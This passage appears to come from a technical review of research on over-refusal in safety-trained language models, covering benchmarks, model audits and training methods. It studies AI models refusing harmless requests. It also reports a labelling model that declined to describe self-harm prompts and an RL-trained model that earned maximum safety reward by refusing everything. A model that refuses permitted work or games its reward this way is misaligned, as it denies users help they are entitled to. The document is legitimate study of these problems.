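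Frustrating twenty users is worthwhile if it withholds instructions that could kill many people, but probably not if it only withholds a rude joke. The ratio can also get much worse. With harmless prompts included in the training data, training on Gupta and colleagues' hardest attacks lowered the attack success rate by 2.8 points more than training on a random half did, but added 19 points of wrongful refusals. If those rates held for the traffic above, the developer would prevent about 3 harmful answers and add 380 needless refusals.

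### XSTest, OR-Bench and their blind spots

XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, written by hand around alarming words and topics, along with harmful counterparts. OR-Bench is far larger, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories. Language models wrote harmful prompts and rewrote them into harmless ones that still look dangerous, and other models filtered the results. Most studies use a subset called Hard-1K, which has 1,319 prompts that even strong models often refuse. A separate set of 655 harmful prompts, OR-Bench Toxic, exposes models that answer everything.

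XSTest is small and public, so its prompts can end up in training data. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, had to retrain two published models before comparing them with their own, because the originals had been trained on XSTest. XSTest may also measure something rather narrow. *SSP-Bench* (2026) ranked models by how often they refused freshly generated borderline questions. That ranking correlated well with OR-Bench's (a rank correlation of 0.78) but weakly and negatively with XSTest's.

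OR-Bench has a more serious problem with its labels. *DDOR* (2026) checked 150 prompts from Hard-1K and 150 from Toxic, and found that OR-Bench's filter had passed 28% of the harmful ones as safe. The published error rates imply that 56 of the 150 Hard-1K prompts were harmful. If that sample is typical, a model should refuse more than a third of Hard-1K, and one that answers nearly all of it isn't safe.

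Both benchmarks consist of single messages in English, so they don't cover long conversations, agentic tasks or other languages. However, Neuwinger and colleagues built harmless prompts in 44 languages from the same templates as their harmful ones.

An average over either benchmark can also hide differences between topics. In *SSP-Bench*, models refused 16.3% of the harmless questions about hate and discrimination but 3.3% of those about illegal activities. A developer can therefore target harmless data at the topics where over-refusal is most common, just as it targets attacks.

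### Where 21 open models stand

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of failure in 21 open-weight models. These figures are for OR-Bench, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
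| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen2.5 7B did well on both measures, and Airavata, a model from India, did badly on both. A model can therefore be safe without refusing often, or refuse often and still be unsafe. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially unrelated to its vulnerability. That is too strong for a sample of 21 models, since their result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4. In *SSP-Bench*, which includes newer commercial models such as Gemini 3, models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Al Hasan and Biswas's audit includes several small regional models that do poorly on both measures, which probably explains part of the difference between the two results. A well-trained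 model may also have fewer easy improvements left, so more of its safety comes from refusing more.

The audit also found that the two judges largely agreed on over-refusal but differed substantially on which answers were harmful, so the last column is less reliable.

None of the 21 is a current frontier model. They range from Llama 2 to Llama 3.3, with Qwen models up to Qwen2.5 and small versions of DeepSeek-R1. Al Hasan and Biswas found that models from the same developer behaved alike across generations, with Llama on the cautious side. This is uncertain, because *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) places Llama 3.3 with DeepSeek-R1 among the models that refuse few safe prompts and comply with more unsafe ones.

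### Building a harmless partner for each harmful prompt

Harmless data helps most when it keeps the model from relying on a shortcut, such as refusing because of a single word. If "kill" appears in 50 training prompts, all harmful, then refusing every prompt that contains it is always correct. Adding 50 harmless prompts that contain "kill" makes the same rule correct only half the time, so the model has to use the rest of the prompt.

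Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, derive matching benign prompts directly from the harmful data. They define a *refusal trigger* as what remains of a harmful prompt once the harm is removed. GPT-4o lists the harmless events in each prompt, then rewrites the prompt to keep those events and remove the harm. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents becomes a request to open one and retrieve documents legally. The researchers then give GPT-4o the rewritten prompt and repeat the extraction if it refuses.

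To test whether models learn these triggers, they also had GPT-4o rewrite each one at three levels of decreasing similarity. A third-level rewrite might ask only how to obtain documents safely from an office. They then took a version of Llama 3 8B with its safeguards removed and trained it on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers. After training, it refused 71.4% of the original triggers and 45.4% of the third-level rewrites, up from 3.6% and 2.0%. In a similar test, Llama 2 7B Chat refused 66.9% and 31.7%, up from 22.2% and 3.2%. Because Llama 2 already refused the triggers more often than the rewrites before this training, the rewrites are also milder in themselves, and similarity to the training data explains only part of the gap.

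The researchers also compared internal activations and found that ordinary questions the trained Llama 2 refused were closer to the triggers, on average, than questions it answered.

They then used the 248 triggers as training data, paired with helpful answers, and compared them with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. The harmful examples were the same in both conditions. They tried three training methods:

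- SFT
- SFT in which each refusal follows a few words of compliance, so the model learns to recover after a bad start
- reinforcement learning with an automatic check for harmful responses

Koala contains ordinary user questions, GSM8K contains school math problems, and JailbreakBench has harmless requests that mirror its harmful ones. SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI are sets of harmful requests.

| Model and training | Refused: Koala | Refused: JailbreakBench, harmless | Refused: GSM8K | Refused: OR-Bench Hard-1K | ASR: SORRY-Bench | ASR: HEx-PHI |
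|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 5.0% | 10% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 85.7% | 84.6% |
| SFT with Alpaca | 57.2% | 96% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| SFT with triggers | 21.1% | 56% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with Alpaca | 6.7% | 67% | 0.0% | 98.5% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with triggers | 4.4% | 18% | 0.0% | 57.1% | 25.3% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 3.3% | 6% | 0.0% | 10.4% | 90.7% | 87.9% |
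| SFT with Alpaca | 43.3% | 90% | 30.4% | 99.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| SFT with triggers | 15.0% | 75% | 0.0% | 51.6% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, before | 7.8% | 56% | 0.2% | 4.9% | 47.6% | 62.4% |
| SFT after a bad start, with Alpaca | 33.3% | 92% | 51.2% | 99.9% | 18.2% | 3.3% |
| SFT after a bad start, with triggers | 12.2% | 39% | 1.0% | 55.3% | 25.1% | 5.8% |

All three models had high attack success rates before training because the Llama 3 and Qwen models started without their safeguards and the attacks on Llama 2 prefilled its responses with compliant text.

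On every harmless test where the two conditions differ, the model trained on triggers refused less, with about a ninetieth of the harmless data. It was also less safe on every harmful test in the table. With SFT, this looks like a good tradeoff. Llama 3's refusals on Koala were 36 points lower than with Alpaca, while its ASR on SORRY-Bench was less than 7 points higher. With reinforcement learning, refusals on Koala were only 2 points lower, while the same ASR was 17 points higher. The better results on JailbreakBench and OR-Bench might still justify this clear loss of safety.

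The study's text describes refusals as falling below their level before training, but this happened on only a few tests. On OR-Bench Hard-1K, refusals after training on triggers were still three to eleven times as common as before.

The Alpaca runs also look suspiciously bad, because a model shouldn't refuse 96% of school mathematics problems after SFT on 22,000 answered instructions. Kim and Kim trained Llama 3.1 on only 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 harmful prompts with stock refusals, and it solved 57% of GSM8K. The weighting of harmful and harmless data may have damaged Xue and colleagues' Alpaca runs, which would exaggerate the advantage of the triggers.

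A smaller experiment avoids most of this problem by using the less similar rewrites as the harmless training data.

| Harmless training data | Refused: Koala | ASR: SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Second-level rewrites | 54.6% | 3.5% |
| Third-level rewrites | 60.3% | 4.2% |

All three sets come from the same harmful prompts and the same rewriting model. The third-level rewrites worked about as badly as Alpaca, so closeness to the harmful prompts seems to matter much more than quantity. This is the best evidence here that targeting the harmless prompts helps, although it covers one model and two benchmarks, and the triggers again made the model somewhat less safe.

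That drawback may be smaller than it looks. The researchers counted any response without a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot" as a successful attack. A model trained on triggers might answer a request to steal documents by explaining how to get them legally, and that answer would be counted as a successful attack.

The method is useful to a team adding red-team data because each new attack can supply its own harmless partner, which automatically adds harmless data in the areas where the team is adding refusals. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) instead starts from a list of 18 types of harmless prompt, including figures of speech, fiction, safe targets and professional contexts. It discards any prompt that the target model never answers helpfully. This keeps bad answers out of the training set, but it may also remove the prompts on which over-refusal is worst.

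### Pairs that reject a refusal

In an ordinary safety pair, the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one is compliant. For a harmless prompt, a developer can reverse this by choosing a helpful answer and rejecting a refusal. DPO on such a pair trains the model towards the helpful answer and away from the needless refusal. If the training data mixes both kinds of pair, the model can't do well by always refusing or always complying.

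Refusals to use as rejected responses are easy to produce. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had Qwen3.5 9B answer prompts under three instructions, one of which told it to decline anything that touched a sensitive subject. The rejected response came from that instruction in 346 of their 465 pairs.

To produce the labels, Llama 3.3 70B records simple facts about each prompt and response, such as the topic, whether the prompt asks for a method, and whether the response refuses. Eight written rules turn these facts into a verdict on each response, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts determines which response is better. From best to worst, the verdicts are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. Anyone who disputes a label can trace it to a particular fact or rule.

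Of the 465 pairs, 373 prefer a helpful answer to an unjustified refusal, and 90 prefer a justified refusal to a harmful answer. After DPO on these pairs, Gemma 4 12B refused an average of 40.8% of OR-Bench Hard-1K and 85.0% of OR-Bench Toxic. Five training runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same rates. Lyu and Rahmani don't report Gemma's results before this training, so we can't tell whether it helped. The Hard-1K rate is also hard to interpret because, if *DDOR*'s sample is typical, over a third of the Hard-1K prompts deserve a refusal. The choice of prompts may have made the training less effective, since 190 of the pairs come from ordinary conversations, which are unlikely to have much in common with harmful prompts.

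Lyu and Rahmani also labelled the same 443 pairs in two ways, once with their rules and once by asking Llama 3.3 directly for a verdict. The two methods disagreed on 93 pairs. The model trained on the rule-based labels refused 40.5% of Hard-1K, while the model trained on Llama's verdicts refused 45.6%. Both refused about 85% of Toxic. Better labels can apparently reduce refusals of harmless prompts without changing refusals of harmful ones, at least by this measure. But a pattern-matching program counted the refusals, and about 70% of the answers to Hard-1K reached the 200-token limit, so the extra answers weren't necessarily useful.

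The rule-based labels marked a refusal as the better response in 84 pairs, and the direct verdicts did so in only 11. Surprisingly, the model trained on the direct verdicts still refused more harmless prompts. One possible explanation is that a model needs enough examples of justified refusal to learn when to refuse, but this experiment wasn't designed to test that.

The labelling model can also leave gaps in the data. In a check against human raters, Llama 3.3 failed to return usable labels for 8 of 200 prompts, and all 8 were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. Llama had refused the task or offered support instead of describing the prompt. A safety-trained labeller can therefore reduce the amount of usable data on self-harm, one of the areas where developers most need it.

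### Harmful prompts can outweigh correct helpful answers

A model may keep refusing harmless prompts even when its training data includes correct, helpful answers to similar ones. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, traced this to how harmful and harmless examples interact during training.

For a harmless prompt that looks harmful, let $g_{\text{help}}$ be the gradient of the training loss for a helpful answer and $g_{\text{refuse}}$ the gradient for a refusal. Let $\bar{g}$ be the combined gradient from harmful prompts with refusals. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the harmful prompts changes the log-probability of refusing the harmless prompt, relative to that of helping, by approximately

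$$\eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\; \bar{g}\rangle.$$

If this is positive, learning to refuse harmful prompts also pushes the model towards refusing the harmless one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the harmful prompts' gradients resembled $g_{\text{refuse}}$ more than $g_{\text{help}}$. They also resembled one another, so their effects add up, whereas the gradients from harmless look-alikes were more scattered. The researchers also noticed that harmful prompts and look-alikes formed separate groups in the model's middle layers but overlapped in later ones. This evidence is weaker because it comes from two-dimensional plots, and groups that overlap in two dimensions can still be separate in the full space.

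GOAL removes the part of each look-alike prompt's gradient that lies along the ten main directions of the harmful prompts' gradients. It also adds a loss that pushes look-alikes and harmful prompts apart inside the model. The training set had 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary harmless ones and 100 look-alikes, and the baseline was plain SFT on the same kind of data.

| Model and training | XSTest answered | OR-Bench Hard-1K answered | Safe on JailbreakBench | Safe on four other sets |
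|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, before | 69.8% | 62.3% | 90% | 97.5% |
| SFT | 80.9% | 58.1% | 96% | 97.7% |
| GOAL | 92.0% | 70.1% | 97% | 98.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, before | 80.0% | 26.5% | 96% | 99.8% |
| SFT | 89.8% | 66.0% | 96% | 97.9% |
| GOAL | 95.1% | 77.0% | 96% | 98.6% |
| Llama 2 13B, before | 75.1% | 20.0% | 96% | 99.8% |
| SFT | 89.8% | 59.0% | 97% | 99.8% |
| GOAL | 92.9% | 73.0% | 97% | 99.8% |

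GOAL improved both safety and helpfulness on Gemma, which had room to improve in both, much as Neuwinger and colleagues' multilingual training did for Apertus 8B. The Llama 2 models already refused nearly every harmful request, so they improved almost entirely in helpfulness, and the 7B model's safety fell by about one point on the four other sets. Surgical, another method in the comparison, changes a model's activations instead of retraining it. On Gemma, it increased helpful answers on all five over-refusal tests but lowered safety on JailbreakBench from 90% to 87%.

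On the Llama models, plain SFT achieved about three quarters of GOAL's gain on Hard-1K, so most of the improvement there came from the data. Chen and colleagues didn't train a model without the 100 look-alikes, so it's unclear how much those contributed beyond the ordinary harmless prompts. If *DDOR*'s labels are right, only about 63% of Hard-1K is harmless, so a model that answers 77% of it must be answering some harmful requests.

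### Mixing harmless prompts into reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model trained only on harmful prompts can earn the highest possible reward by refusing everything. Kim and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5 1.5B to reason before answering. The safety reward soon reached its maximum, the responses became very short, and the model refused harmless prompts too.

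The TARS recipe gives harmful and harmless prompts separate rewards. For a harmful prompt, a moderation model scores the answer for several kinds of harm. If the highest score is $s$, the reward is 1 when $s$ is below 0.1, and $1-s$ otherwise. For a harmless prompt, the reward comes from a model that rates helpfulness, so a needless refusal should score poorly. Two fifths of the pool of harmful prompts came from Rainbow Teaming attacks on the model itself. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, and the other half came from an easier part of OR-Bench, where harmless prompts resemble harmful ones.

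Kim and colleagues trained each model on 2,000 prompts, of which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were harmful. They measured safety under four kinds of attack on HarmBench, and helpfulness on XSTest. A larger share of harmful prompts made the models safer but also made them refuse more harmless prompts. Changing the ratio therefore only trades safety against helpfulness, as adding more safety examples did for Pham and colleagues.

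Two other changes improved the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Models that reasoned before answering balanced the two better than models trained by the same reinforcement learning without reasoning. Adding the OR-Bench prompts reduced refusals without making the models less safe, particularly when at least half of the prompts were harmful. This supports Xue and colleagues' finding that benign prompts resembling harmful ones have an effect that ordinary instructions don't. Kim and colleagues present these results only in graphs, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

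With SFT and DPO, changing the share of harmful prompts had little effect on safety. This result may be specific to that setup, because when Gupta and colleagues added harmless data to their fine-tuning of Llama 3, the model became much less likely to refuse harmless prompts but more vulnerable to attack.

It is also unclear how many look-alikes a mixture needs. Kim and colleagues took half of their harmless prompts from OR-Bench. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a similar mixture, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but only a tenth of the harmless ones come from OR-Bench.
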